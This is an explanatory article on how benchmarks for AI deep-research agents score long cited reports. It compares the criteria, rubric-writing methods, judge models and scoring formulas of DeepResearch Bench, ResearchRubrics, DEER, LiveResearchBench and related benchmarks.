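# Judging AI-written research reports: the criteria benchmarks use and where they overlap

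## How a benchmark scores a research report

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, plans its research, searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of requests and a fixed procedure for scoring the agents' reports. Many such benchmarks now exist, and *DRACO* (2026), which a team at Perplexity built, compares itself with thirteen others. Benchmark designers use similar words for different things, so a score means little unless the reader knows which criteria it measures.

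*Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), divides the agent's work into four parts. The agent breaks the request into smaller questions, finds and filters material, keeps a working memory of what it has found, and writes an answer that names its sources. It works in a loop that it can repeat many times, because what it reads early on changes what it needs to look for next.

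How much searching counts as "deep" is mostly convention. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical minimum at 20 pieces of information from 10 queries, with at least one step that requires real reasoning. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) refers to hundreds of live websites. The resulting reports are long, sometimes dozens of pages, and someone has to judge their quality.

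### Why an answer key fails

According to Shi and colleagues, evaluators of systems that return short answers check whether the search found the right documents and whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. That works for a question such as what year a treaty took effect, but not for the worked example in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which asks for an analysis of how remote work affects commercial real estate in major US cities and for recommended investment strategies. One good analyst might focus on empty offices in San Francisco and advise selling, while another might look at warehouses in ten cities and advise buying. Both reports could be excellent even though almost none of their sentences would match.

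Du and colleagues consider a definitive answer to such requests almost impossible to establish. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, add that a single reference answer rarely captures all the relevant knowledge. Checking a report's facts one at a time can catch unsupported statements, as Huang and colleagues point out, but it cannot penalise omissions, so a report containing only five true sentences about office rents would pass.

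(Some benchmarks avoid the problem by setting tasks that do have right answers. One of them, from the company FutureSearch, has almost the same name as the benchmark of Du and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, lists the scoring methods: precision, recall, a combination of the two, or simply one point for a correct answer. A score of 0.5 there has nothing to do with a score of 50 on DeepResearch Bench, and it is worth checking which of the two a leaderboard means.)

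Having experts read every report is slow. Du and colleagues found that even a PhD-level reader typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per report, so scoring one agent on a benchmark of 100 tasks would take 50 to 100 hours, even with only one reader per report. The language model they chose as judge cost about 13 cents per task. Benchmark designers therefore split quality into separate criteria and have a model do most of the reading. Five terms describe how this scoring works.

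| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A quality on which a report receives a score | Coverage: how much of the needed content the report contains |
| Rubric item | One specific check under a criterion, usually a yes-or-no question for one task | Does the report give office vacancy rates for major US cities? |
| Judge model | A language model that reads the report and gives the scores | GPT-5.5, which scores report quality on DeepResearch Bench today |
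| Reference report | A report on the same task against which the judge compares the new one | A report that Google's Gemini agent wrote in April 2025 |
| Weight | The share of the total score that a criterion or rubric item receives | 0.35 for depth of analysis, in a request about the feasibility of an investment |

The terms in this table differ from those in the original paper, where Du and colleagues call criteria "dimensions" and rubric items "criteria". Their judge gives each item a mark from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. The same laboratory's follow-up benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, uses 9,430 yes-or-no items.

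### One task through DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench is a convenient example because many developers report scores on it. To build it, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone started with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. They used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sort them into 22 fields. The project page lists science and technology, and business and finance, as the largest fields.

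Those proportions determined how many tasks each field would get. People with a PhD or more than five years of senior experience then wrote the tasks, 50 in English and 50 in Chinese, and the authors screened them. The mix of topics therefore follows real demand, but the tasks are deliberately harder than ordinary queries because the authors wanted to find the upper limit of what agents can do. The 100 tasks cover 22 fields, so each field has fewer than five on average, too few to give much support to any claim that an agent is good at, say, law or transport.

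The remote-work request comes from the instructions that Du and colleagues give the judge model, where it shows how to turn a request into rubric items. It is not one of the 100 tasks, but it illustrates what happens to a task just as well.

First the developer runs the agent on the request and saves the finished report. Two separate pipelines then evaluate it. RACE scores the report's quality, and FACT checks its citations.

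RACE first uses a language model to remove every link, citation mark and reference list from the report, because long or messy citation formats can interfere with the judge's scoring. As a result, the judge scores the report's quality without access to its citations.

The scoring then rests on four fixed criteria. In the paper's words, followed by plainer ones, they are comprehensiveness (coverage), insight (analytical depth), instruction following (task compliance, or whether the report did what the request asked) and readability (presentation quality). The criteria stay the same for every task, but a judge model sets their weights task by task and writes rubric items under each. For coverage of the remote-work request, the worked example includes these items:

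- how far remote work has spread, by industry and population group (weight 0.15)
- its effects on offices, shops and industrial space, with data on vacancies, rents and valuations (0.20)
- differences between cities (0.15)
- wider economic and social consequences, such as effects on transport and on businesses that depend on office workers (0.10)

The judge model then reads the new report alongside the reference report and marks both on every item. Du and colleagues use this comparison because, in early experiments, judges who saw only one report tended to give everything high marks, which hid real differences. The final score is the new report's percentage of the two reports' combined points, so 50 means that both earned the same number of points.

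FACT evaluates the report with its citations left in. A language model extracts each statement together with the web address cited for it, and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. A separate tool fetches the text of each page. The model then decides whether the page in each pair supports the statement. FACT uses these decisions to calculate citation accuracy, which is the share of these statements that the cited page supports, and effective citations, which is the average number of supported statements per task.

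FACT counts a statement as supported even when it accurately repeats a mistaken blog post, and it excludes statements that have no citation. The Meituan LongCat Team, which builds a competing agent, notes in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) that support from a page doesn't establish that the source is authoritative or that the claim is true.

### What comes out

Each agent gets seven numbers. Those below come from the original evaluation in spring 2025, in which Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge quality. The agents are long out of date, but the full set of results shows how the numbers relate to each other. The last row is an ordinary language model with a search tool.

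| System | Coverage | Depth | Task compliance | Presentation | Overall | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.53 | 48.50 | 49.18 | 49.44 | 48.88 | 81.44 | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.87 | 45.25 | 49.27 | 47.14 | 46.98 | 77.96 | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 40.69 | 39.39 | 46.40 | 44.28 | 42.25 | 90.24 | 31.26 |
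| Grok Deeper Search | 37.97 | 35.37 | 46.30 | 44.05 | 40.24 | 83.59 | 8.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 24.82 | 22.82 | 35.12 | 35.08 | 28.48 | 94.04 | 9.78 |

Of the sixteen systems in the evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall score and the highest citation accuracy. It made few citations, but nearly all of them supported the statements they were attached to. Google's agent, which had the highest overall score, had more than eleven times as many supported statements per report as Claude. By a rough calculation, it also had about 25 statements per report that the cited page did not support, compared with about three for Perplexity's agent. Whether the extra supported statements justify the extra unsupported ones depends on what the reader wants the report for. The overall score doesn't help with that decision because it includes neither citation accuracy nor the number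 of supported statements.

Du and colleagues take OpenAI's 0.09-point lead over Google in task compliance as a sign that the criteria measure somewhat separate things, but the lead seems far too small to support that conclusion. Google's overall score of nearly 50 is unsurprising because the reference reports came from Google's own agent, so the judge was comparing the product with itself.

The reference reports still date from April 2025, but the judge has changed. After Google announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maintainers of the *DeepResearch Bench* code repository tested candidate replacements against human experts. In May 2026 they switched to GPT-5.5 to judge quality and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to judge citations. They kept two leaderboards during the changeover because scores from different judges are not comparable.

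The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives overall scores from September 2026 under the new judge of 55.25 for LongCat's own agent, 54.95 for ChatGPT's, 53.43 for Claude's and 50.21 for Gemini's. The scale flattens differences, which makes the gains from well over a year of progress look modest. A score of 55 means the agent received roughly 55 points for every 45 that went to the reference. LongCat's 55.25 can't be compared with the 57.00 that led the table in April 2026, because that score came from the old judge.

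### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to decide what to build. The LongCat team ran its previous model with a simple search-and-write routine and scored 47.65 on DeepResearch Bench. The same model scored 53.58 inside a new program that plans the report, assigns sections to parallel researchers and edits the result. A newer model in that program scored 55.25. Most of the gain came from reorganising the work, which developers can consider before spending money on training.

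The team's agent has the highest overall score of the four but trails ChatGPT's on presentation, 49.96 to 51.51, which a developer would miss by looking only at the total. However, all seven scores give limited help in finding out why a report is weak, because both pipelines start from the finished text. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) likewise argues that a score for the final report does not adequately reflect how the agent reasoned or looked for information.

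Developers also compete for rank. Between 20 March and 16 April 2026, the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench* announced three different leaders, with scores of 56.13, 56.23 and 57.00. Companies use such placings in their marketing. In June, Octen (2026), which sells search infrastructure for AI, issued a press release about its third place.

A buyer who reads that press release still has to decide which reports to trust. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* describes two polished, confident reports that arrive before a major decision and reach different conclusions. An overall RACE score is little help in choosing between them, because the judge scored both reports with their evidence removed. The citation figures are more useful, but they are often not published. The LongCat team does not report them, and *Planner-Centric Reinforcement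 Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) gives only the quality score in its main results, though its authors ran both pipelines.

The third group trains models on scores of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training makes the highly graded behaviour more likely. Chen, Faria and colleagues write in *DR Tulu 2* that training a research agent this way requires a set of questions, a way to verify the answers and an environment to search in. When the answer is a report, rubric items can be used to verify it. The LongCat team pairs each training question with a rubric whose factual items must all be backed by evidence. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a method that uses rubrics to credit the steps of an agent's research, and evaluates the trained agent on DeepResearch Bench, among other benchmarks.

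The choice of criteria probably matters most to people who use the scores to train models. A buyer can notice that a high-scoring report is padded and discount the score, but training uses the score as it is. If the rubric items reward mentioning a topic and nothing penalises treating it shallowly, the model will likely learn to mention everything, however briefly.

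## Choosing the criteria and turning them into checks

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists scores for the team's agent of 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench, 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II and 79.83 on the benchmark from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmarks differ in their tasks, some of their judge models and what their scores measure. A DeepResearch Bench score is the report's share of the combined points given to it and a reference report. The other two scores are roughly the share of required checks that the reports pass, which depends heavily on who wrote the checks and how strict the checks are.

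### Two attempts to list what matters

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) started from what four existing benchmarks measure: DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics, LiveResearchBench and DeepResearchGym. Language-model agents read the benchmarks' documentation, judge prompts, rubrics and source code, and listed every separate quality that a judge had to score, 48 in all, with a short description of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then sorted the 48 by meaning into four groups: task compliance, analytical depth, presentation quality and source quality.

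The model's one rule for sorting was that every group needed members from more than one benchmark. Without this rule, it might have reproduced the benchmarks as groups. But the rule also prevents a quality that only one benchmark scores from having its own group, however important it is, and the method can't find anything that all four teams overlooked. The four groups are therefore a good description of what benchmark designers had in common in 2025, but weaker evidence about what makes a report good.

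To check the groups, Ben Avraham and colleagues plotted the 48 descriptions on a map that places similar texts close together. Descriptions in the same group tended to be near each other, which makes it less likely that the groups are arbitrary but doesn't show that four is the right number of groups.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from 80 standards that professions in 20 fields set for their own reports, including the PRISMA guideline for systematic reviews, the Chicago Manual of Style, the US Federal Rules of Evidence and the American disclosure rules for listed companies. A panel with experience in building research agents and reviewing papers merged the common requirements into five dimensions of report quality, then added two for how research agents use outside information. Ten independent experts voted pass or fail on each entry, and only entries that passed stayed in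 the final list, which has seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions.

The voters came from computer science, AI, biology, chemistry, mathematics and psychology. None came from law, finance or history, although the list drew on standards from all three fields. The case for using the list across professions therefore depends more on the standards than on the voters.

Starting from professional norms led DEER to include scope, a subdimension that the benchmarks had mostly overlooked. It covers whether a report states what it includes, leaves out and assumes. None of the four benchmarks behind DREAM has a named criterion for this. Reports also tend to be weak on scope, which scores 3.8 out of 10 in slides from the *DEER* team, compared with 5.1 for completeness and 5.4 for helpfulness.

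Adding criteria doesn't always improve a benchmark. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) started with seven general criteria and extra ones for each type of request. After expert review, five general criteria remained and the extras became yes-or-no checks.

### Where the named criteria fall

Ben Avraham and colleagues placed the criteria of the first four benchmarks in the table below. The placements for DRACO and DEER follow their designers' definitions.

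| Benchmark | Task compliance | Analytical depth | Presentation quality | Source quality | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Instruction following; comprehensiveness | Insight | Readability | Citation accuracy; effective citations | – |
| DeepResearchGym | Report relevance | Insightfulness | Clarity | Retrieval faithfulness | – |
| ResearchRubrics | Explicit requirements; implicit requirements; instruction following | Synthesis of information | Communication quality | Use of references | Redundancy (penalty items for verbosity) |
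| LiveResearchBench | Coverage and comprehensiveness | Analysis depth | Presentation and organization | Citation association; citation accuracy; factual and logical consistency | Consistency; redundancy (scored under depth) |
| DRACO | No separate criterion | Breadth and depth of analysis | Presentation quality | Factual accuracy; citation quality | Completeness (scored under depth); objectivity (scored under presentation) |
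| DEER | Request fulfilment | Analytical soundness | Structural coherence; format and style | Information sufficiency; information integrity | Ethics and compliance |

Six of DEER's seven dimensions fit fairly easily into the four groups. The exception, ethics and compliance, covers neutral handling of sensitive topics, attention to possible harm, and balance between viewpoints. DEER was not among the benchmarks that Ben Avraham and colleagues sorted, but including it might not have led to a group for ethics, because no other benchmark in the table has a named criterion for it. Some do penalise harm under other headings. *DRACO*'s heaviest penalties, for example, are for dangerous medical advice.

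Benchmarks also differ on where objectivity belongs. DRACO treats an objective tone as part of presentation, while DEER treats fair treatment of opposing views as part of ethics. These are different qualities, since a report can argue only one side in neutral language.

Benchmarks differ even more in which criterion covers redundancy. In Wang and colleagues' LiveResearchBench, filler lowers the score for depth. In DEER, repetition between sections lowers the score for structure. *CompareDR* (2026), which scores reports both singly and in pairs, includes how efficiently someone can read the report in its readability criterion, so padding might lower that score.

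The consistency criterion in LiveResearchBench seems misplaced under source quality. The judge checks for contradictions inside the report, and its instructions exclude factual accuracy, so a report that repeats the same false figure throughout would get full marks for consistency.

Even criteria in the same column can measure different things. Six of the ten presentation questions in LiveResearchBench are about citations and reference lists, such as whether every citation has an entry in the list. DeepResearch Bench's RACE method removes citations before judging, so broken references would greatly lower an agent's presentation score in LiveResearchBench but wouldn't affect it in DeepResearch Bench.

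### Who writes the checks

A named criterion is still too vague to score. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which reuses the RACE method, defines depth in one sentence as analysing causes, impacts and trends and giving valuable insights. Someone has to decide what that requires of a report on, say, remote work and office rents.

Benchmarks differ most in how they choose criteria and turn them into checks. Sharma and colleagues had people write every item, while Du and colleagues had a language model do it. DeepResearch Bench II takes its items from articles by experts. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write far more items than needed, then discarded most of them.

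| Benchmark | Origin of the items | Tasks | Items | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | Three people per task | 101 | 2,593 | Over 2,800 hours |
| DeepResearch Bench | A language model, task by task | 100 | About 25 per task | None for the items |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Extraction from expert articles, then human revision | 132 | 9,430 | Over 400 hours |
| FinResearchBench II | Language models, then two automatic filters | 104 | 2,600 | Three analysts judged a sample |

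For ResearchRubrics, one person drafts a request and its items, a second works through them with the first until they agree, and a third reviews the result independently. Sharma and colleagues did not let a model suggest any items, because they worry that reviewers who start from a model's list will stay too close to it. Having people write the items probably helps most with what they call implicit requirements, which are points that a well-informed person would expect without asking for them. Their example is an explanation of a medical treatment, which should mention side effects or costs. Missed implicit requirements and weak synthesis together made up 45 to 50% of the failures of the three agents they tested.

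All this takes a little over an hour of work per item, including the time spent on the requests. The writers are called experts, but they were not specialists in each subject. They had a strong background in science or engineering, were good at designing tasks and chose topics they knew. Items written by hand go out of date, as Ben Avraham and colleagues point out, and they can't be reused for a new request.

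RACE avoids these drawbacks by having a model write the items, which it can do for any request, including one that a buyer has just thought of. But the items then reflect that model's priorities, and if it resembles the model inside the agent, both may well miss the same things. The model also relies on its training data, so its items for a request about TikTok's legal status in the United States could be a year out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues therefore have an agent search the web before it writes the items.

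Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase their human-written items, then measured how well judge models agreed with people. Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert work, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model's rewriting can change what an item means. They didn't test items that a model had written from scratch.

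Several teams combine the two approaches. For LiveResearchBench, GPT-5 split each request into questions, which experts then corrected. A request for the size of the US market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025 produced questions such as whether the report gives the market size for both years and whether it focuses on the US. These questions are easy to check, but they mostly restate the request, so they reveal little about what the user forgot to ask for.

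Experts wrote DRACO's items with a model's help, taking 45 to 60 minutes for the first draft of each task's list. Perplexity then ran its own agent on the task and sent the list back if the agent scored above 90%. About 45% of the tasks went back, which suggests that first drafts tend to be lenient (or that many of the tasks were too easy).

DEER uses the same items for every task. Han and colleagues turned the five report-quality dimensions into 46 criteria and then into 101 items. Of these, 66 check that required parts are present and 35 check how well the report handles them. Separate software measures the two dimensions on outside information. Because the items never change, a developer can trace a weak score to the more specific scores beneath it. In the team's slides, for example, a completeness score of 5.1 is traced to a score of 2.3 for whether the report develops its major requirements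 sufficiently. RACE doesn't allow this across tasks because each task has different items.

Fixed items have to be general, though, and general items are hard to apply without knowing the subject. Han and colleagues compared five judge models with experts on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. Judges that gave only an overall impression had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings. Adding the dimensions raised it to 0.66, and splitting them into detailed items lowered it to 0.64. These differences are small compared with the variation between judges. The correlation reached 0.73 only when the judge also received a specialist's notes on what a good report for that task must contain, so knowledge of the task seems to have helped more than extra items did.

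Extracting items from expert articles takes less expert time to capture that knowledge. DeepResearch Bench II used over 400 hours of expert time for its 9,430 items, according to the LongCat report, or about two and a half minutes per item. The items cover recall of information, analysis and presentation. Each task has 71 on average, almost three times as many as in ResearchRubrics. The drawback is that the items come from what one author chose to write, so an agent that takes a different but equally good approach will fail many of them. This may partly explain why even LongCat's agent passes only about half.

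*RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a method that depends less on a single author by comparing expert reports of the same type and keeping the kinds of analysis that recur. The resulting checks show which of these analyses a report has completed, but not whether its arguments are valid. The designers leave validity out of the combined score because their general rules for judging it still need validation. Huang and colleagues list Wikipedia and graphs of research topics as other sources for the content that benchmarks expect in a report.

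Luan and colleagues instead wanted items that separate one product from another. They took 104 questions that users had asked a financial research service, such as whether Aluminum Corporation of China has long-term investment value, and collected a report on each from ten products. Models read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no items. Three judge models then applied each item to all ten reports on its question. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 items on which the judges agreed for all ten reports, then removed those that gave every report the same result, which left 2,600.

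The second step removed 1,087 items, of which all ten reports had passed 1,056 and failed 31. The items that every report passed made up almost three in ten of those left after the first step, which suggests that models produce too many easy checks when they write items from finished reports. Removing the 1,087 items left the ranking of the products unchanged but widened the gap between best and worst from about 26 to 36 percentage points. The pass rate of Kimi, the leader, fell from 69.95% to 58.58%, and Perplexity's fell from 44.32% to 22.23%.

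The reports are the same in both sets of figures. The pass rate fell because the filter removed the needs that every product meets, so a pass rate of 22% on the filtered items doesn't mean that a report contains 22% of what an investor needs. The method is also likely to miss content that all ten products left out, since the items come from the reports themselves.

Requiring judges to be unanimous probably also changes the mix of items. When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times, its verdicts changed on 10% of the items about insight and 7% of those about following instructions. A filter for agreement would tend to remove the more interpretive checks, which are the ones that measure depth. Luan and colleagues call the surviving items "gold", but they use the word to mean that the checks are reproducible and informative, not that each one is proven correct.

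Later benchmarks can reuse these choices. CompareDR adapted 700 of its 1,099 criteria from the rubrics of earlier benchmarks and added only 192 new ones. It reworded the adapted criteria, but could easily have inherited gaps in the earlier lists.

### How a verdict becomes a number

Suppose an item requires office vacancy rates for ten cities and a report gives seven. The report gets 0 under strict yes-or-no scoring, 0.5 if the scheme allows half marks, and perhaps 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A judge who counts contradictions deducts nothing, because an omission is not a contradiction. A judge who compares the report with a reference report that covers only four cities rates it as the better of the two.

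Most benchmarks use one or two of these forms throughout. Wang and colleagues chose a form for each criterion after preliminary trials and then checked the choices against human judgement.

| Criterion in LiveResearchBench | Scoring form | Calculation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes-or-no checklist for each task | Share of items passed | 100% |
| Presentation | The same ten yes-or-no questions for every task | Share of questions passed | 98.3% |
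| Consistency | Count of contradictions | 100 for none, 90 for one or two, 80 for three or four, down to 10 for 18 or more | 82.0% |
| Citation coverage | Count of claims without a proper citation | Same scale | 85.9% |
| Analytical depth | Comparison with a report by a fixed rival agent | Share of comparisons won, leaving out ties | 92.5% |
| Citation support | Step-by-step check of each link | Number of dead links, irrelevant links and unsupported claims | 87.1% |

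The figures in the last column, which come from slides by Wang and colleagues, are weaker evidence than they seem. For coverage and presentation, a person saw the verdicts of three judge models and said which they preferred. The figures show how often that choice included at least one of the two models the benchmark now uses, so 100% doesn't mean that the final score always matched the person's own. For consistency and citation coverage, people checked 128 faults the judges had reported and confirmed 82% and 85.9% of them. These percentages show how many of the reported faults were real, but not how many faults the judges missed.

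Wang and colleagues also tried having judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10, but dropped this method because the ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The judges tended to form a favourable overall impression and then stop looking for problems. RACE and DEER also use ten-point scales, but they apply them to many narrow items instead of a whole criterion, and RACE adds a reference report. The low agreement may therefore come less from the scale than from how much the judge has to sum up in one number.

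Strict yes-or-no scoring forces the judge to look for something specific. In the coverage checklist, an item that requires a name, a date and a working link fails if any of the three is missing. It also fails if the report only explains how to find the answer or says the information is unavailable. That last rule seems harsh when the information doesn't exist, because an honest report then scores no better than one that ignores the question.

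Partial credit softens this but makes scoring less reliable. Sharma and colleagues scored the same reports with and without it. Allowing half marks raised Google's agent from 61.5% to 67.7% and Perplexity's from 48.7% to 56.6%, and left the ranking of the three agents unchanged. Agreement between judge models and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that partial credit mostly adds ambiguity. Some of the drop is expected, though, because it is harder to agree on one of three labels than one of two.

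A reader comparing results needs to know which version a paper used. *Dr.Credit*, for example, uses yes-or-no scores for ResearchRubrics but scores each item in another benchmark, ResearchQA, as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Length also has opposite effects on scores from checklists and scores from fault counts. A longer report is more likely to contain what a checklist requires. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score (roughly 0.24 to 0.28) for the agents from Google and OpenAI. But a longer report also has more room for contradictions and uncited claims, and LiveResearchBench doesn't adjust its fault counts for length. A report with six uncited claims loses 30 points whether it is three pages long or forty. OpenAI's o3 agent, which writes some of the longest reports in that benchmark, scored 85.0 for coverage and 30.9 for citation coverage. Length doesn't explain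 the whole gap, since Wang and colleagues also found that the agent often leaves important claims uncited.

(A yes-or-no item can describe a fault too, in which case a yes costs points. Of DRACO's 3,934 items, 415 work this way, and they make up almost a third of its items on presentation.)

Wang and colleagues have the judge assess depth by comparing two reports, because there is no obvious list of what a deep report must contain. The judge gives each report up to five points on each of five aspects, such as chains of cause and effect or criticism of the evidence. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours whichever report comes first. A lead of more than one point out of 25 counts as a win. The result is a win rate against one rival, an open-source agent running on GPT-5, so a system can have a high win rate even if both sets of reports are shallow.

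If a judge can assess a requirement from one report alone, CompareDR scores it from 1 to 5, with a written description of what the scores mean for that requirement. It assesses other criteria by comparing two reports directly. A buyer who wants to know whether a report is good enough to use needs a 1-to-5 score, because winning a comparison only shows that the other report was worse.

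## Judging whether the report does what was asked

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare two subscription plans, recommend one for a budget of $25 a month and put the comparison in a table. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, use a made-up case like this to illustrate the rubric items in their benchmark, which has 203 everyday and professional tasks in Chinese and English. The agent's report could leave out the table, give the price of only one plan, or spend two pages on the history of the company that sells them. Each of these is a different kind of failure:

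- Instruction following is whether the report obeys what the request explicitly says, including any rules about format, scope or what to leave out.
- Coverage is how much of the content that a good answer needs appears in the report, including content that the user didn't think to ask for.
- Relevance is how much of the report addresses the question.

Few benchmarks measure relevance separately. One that does is ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions described in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026). An early look at agents' reports had suggested that the agents strayed from the subject more often than they made things up.

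Instruction following and coverage overlap, because users often ask for some of the content that a good answer needs. In LIFESEARCH, recommending a plan counts as instruction following, giving both monthly fees counts as coverage, and using a table counts as presentation, even though a user could ask for all three in one sentence. The annotators also label each item as explicit or implicit, so a developer can separate missed instructions from missed expectations under any criterion.

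Instruction following and coverage can also diverge in practice. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a user's files and a fixed collection of useful, misleading and irrelevant web pages. A judge model scored instruction following against a checklist based on the request, and coverage against facts from the files and the useful pages. The researchers then enlarged the collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by adding more unhelpful pages.

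| Model | Instruction following, 64,000 tokens | Instruction following, 512,000 tokens | Coverage of web facts, 64,000 tokens | Coverage of web facts, 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 84.5 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

The gap between the two scores means little by itself, because one checklist may be harder than the other. The change in each score is more informative. When the useful pages became harder to find, Claude's coverage score fell by 13.5 points, while its instruction-following score hardly changed. An agent can apparently produce something for every part of a request while missing much of the material, so a high instruction-following score is weak evidence that the search went well.

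### Where each benchmark puts coverage

RACE, the quality-scoring method in DeepResearch Bench, scores instruction following and coverage separately. Du and colleagues define instruction following as whether the report follows the research topic closely and answers the questions directly. Coverage means including the key areas without omitting important parts. This definition of instruction following is closer to relevance than to obeying a rule about format, so a low score could mean that the agent ignored an instruction or that it strayed from the topic.

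In the taxonomy of Ben Avraham and colleagues, task compliance includes both explicit constraints and the unstated expectation of full coverage. But their evaluation method, DREAM, measures only coverage under this heading. A report could ignore a required format or mention a forbidden topic without losing points for task compliance. Off-topic details count against writing quality instead, where they affect about a twelfth of the score.

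*DRACO* has no separate criterion for instruction following and places completeness under breadth and depth of analysis, which has an average of 8.6 items per task. But its factual accuracy items probably also measure much of a report's coverage. About 20 of these items per task give points for stating a particular fact correctly, and a report fails the item if it omits the fact or gets it wrong. A report may therefore score low on accuracy because it says too little, even if everything in it is true.

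| Benchmark or method | Explicit instructions | Needed content | Staying on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Instruction following | Comprehensiveness | Part of instruction following |
| DREAM | No separate measure | Key-Information Coverage | Part of writing quality |
| DRACO | No separate criterion | Breadth and depth of analysis; factual accuracy | Penalty items |
| ResearchRubrics | Explicit requirements; instruction following | Explicit and implicit requirements | Penalty items |
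| LIFESEARCH | Instruction following | Information coverage | No separate criterion |
| DR³-Eval | Instruction following | Information recall | No separate measure |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | No separate measure | Answer recall | Answer relevance |

If a developer improves an agent's search so that its reports contain more of the needed facts, the agent will score higher on coverage in RACE, but on accuracy and depth in DRACO. Someone who compares only the headings could mistake this for two different improvements.

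### Who decides what a good answer needs

A judge can find the explicit instructions in the request. To score coverage, it also needs a list of what the report should contain, and benchmarks get this list from very different sources.

People write the list of criteria for ResearchRubrics and mark each one as mandatory or optional. Sharma and colleagues separate what the user asks for from constraints on how to provide it. If the user asks for a report that compares X and Y and recommends one, the comparison and the recommendation are explicit requirements. An instruction to leave out topic Z falls under instruction following. Implicit requirements are expectations the user doesn't state.

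Most of the explicit requirements that agents missed were mandatory, while most of the implicit ones they missed were optional. Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents meet the basic unstated needs but miss the finer points that distinguish professional work from adequate work. They also point out that a total score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish.

*DeepResearchGym* (2025) takes its requests from Researchy Questions, an existing set of questions from real users. As Ben Avraham and colleagues describe it, the judge checks whether a report covers documents that users clicked on. This way, nobody has to guess what users wanted. But people can click only on what the search engine shows them, and they often click on a page that turns out to be useless. The clicks also miss any document published after they were recorded.

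DeepResearch Bench II takes its list of facts from an expert's article on the same question. Unlike a click, the article at least reflects an expert's judgment about which facts matter. But the list leaves out anything newer than the article.

Xie and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the useful documents first and then writing a request that an agent can answer only by combining them with the user's files. This gives them good reason to believe that their list is complete, but it limits the kind of request they can use. They rejected 105 of 280 candidate tasks because the request had several plausible interpretations or no single route to an answer. Many ordinary research requests, including the one about remote work, would be rejected for the same reasons.

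DREAM's measure, Key-Information Coverage, uses an agent that does its own research:

1. The agent reads the request and chooses its tools, which include web search and searches of research papers and code.
2. It looks for current sources and picks out the facts that a complete answer must contain.
3. It turns each fact into a yes-or-no question about the report.
4. A judge model with no web access answers the questions, and the score is the share of questions answered yes.

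To test whether searching helps, Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate items from a language model alone, an agent without search and an agent with search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings for relevance to the request were 0.84, 0.88 and 0.94. The ratings for whether someone could verify the item were 0.73, 0.75 and 0.91, so search seems to help most in making items checkable. However, people rated only the items on each list, so an important fact that the agent never found would not have lowered the ratings.

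Asking is the most direct way to find out what a user needs, but an agent that asks can lose all its points. In LIFESEARCH, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 12 agents tested, at 63.4%, yet it sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of starting work. No user was there to reply, so the run could end without a report. In real use, the same question might have led to a better report, at least when the request was unclear.

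### When more coverage means less relevance

A checklist of needed content gives an agent a reason to add material and no reason to remove any. ScholarQA-CS2 counters this by scoring two shares:

- Answer recall is the share of needed points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question.

For each question, language models propose the points a report needs to cover and merge them into a list that includes only content, not style. To assess relevance, the judge model reads the whole report and flags every paragraph that doesn't address the question.

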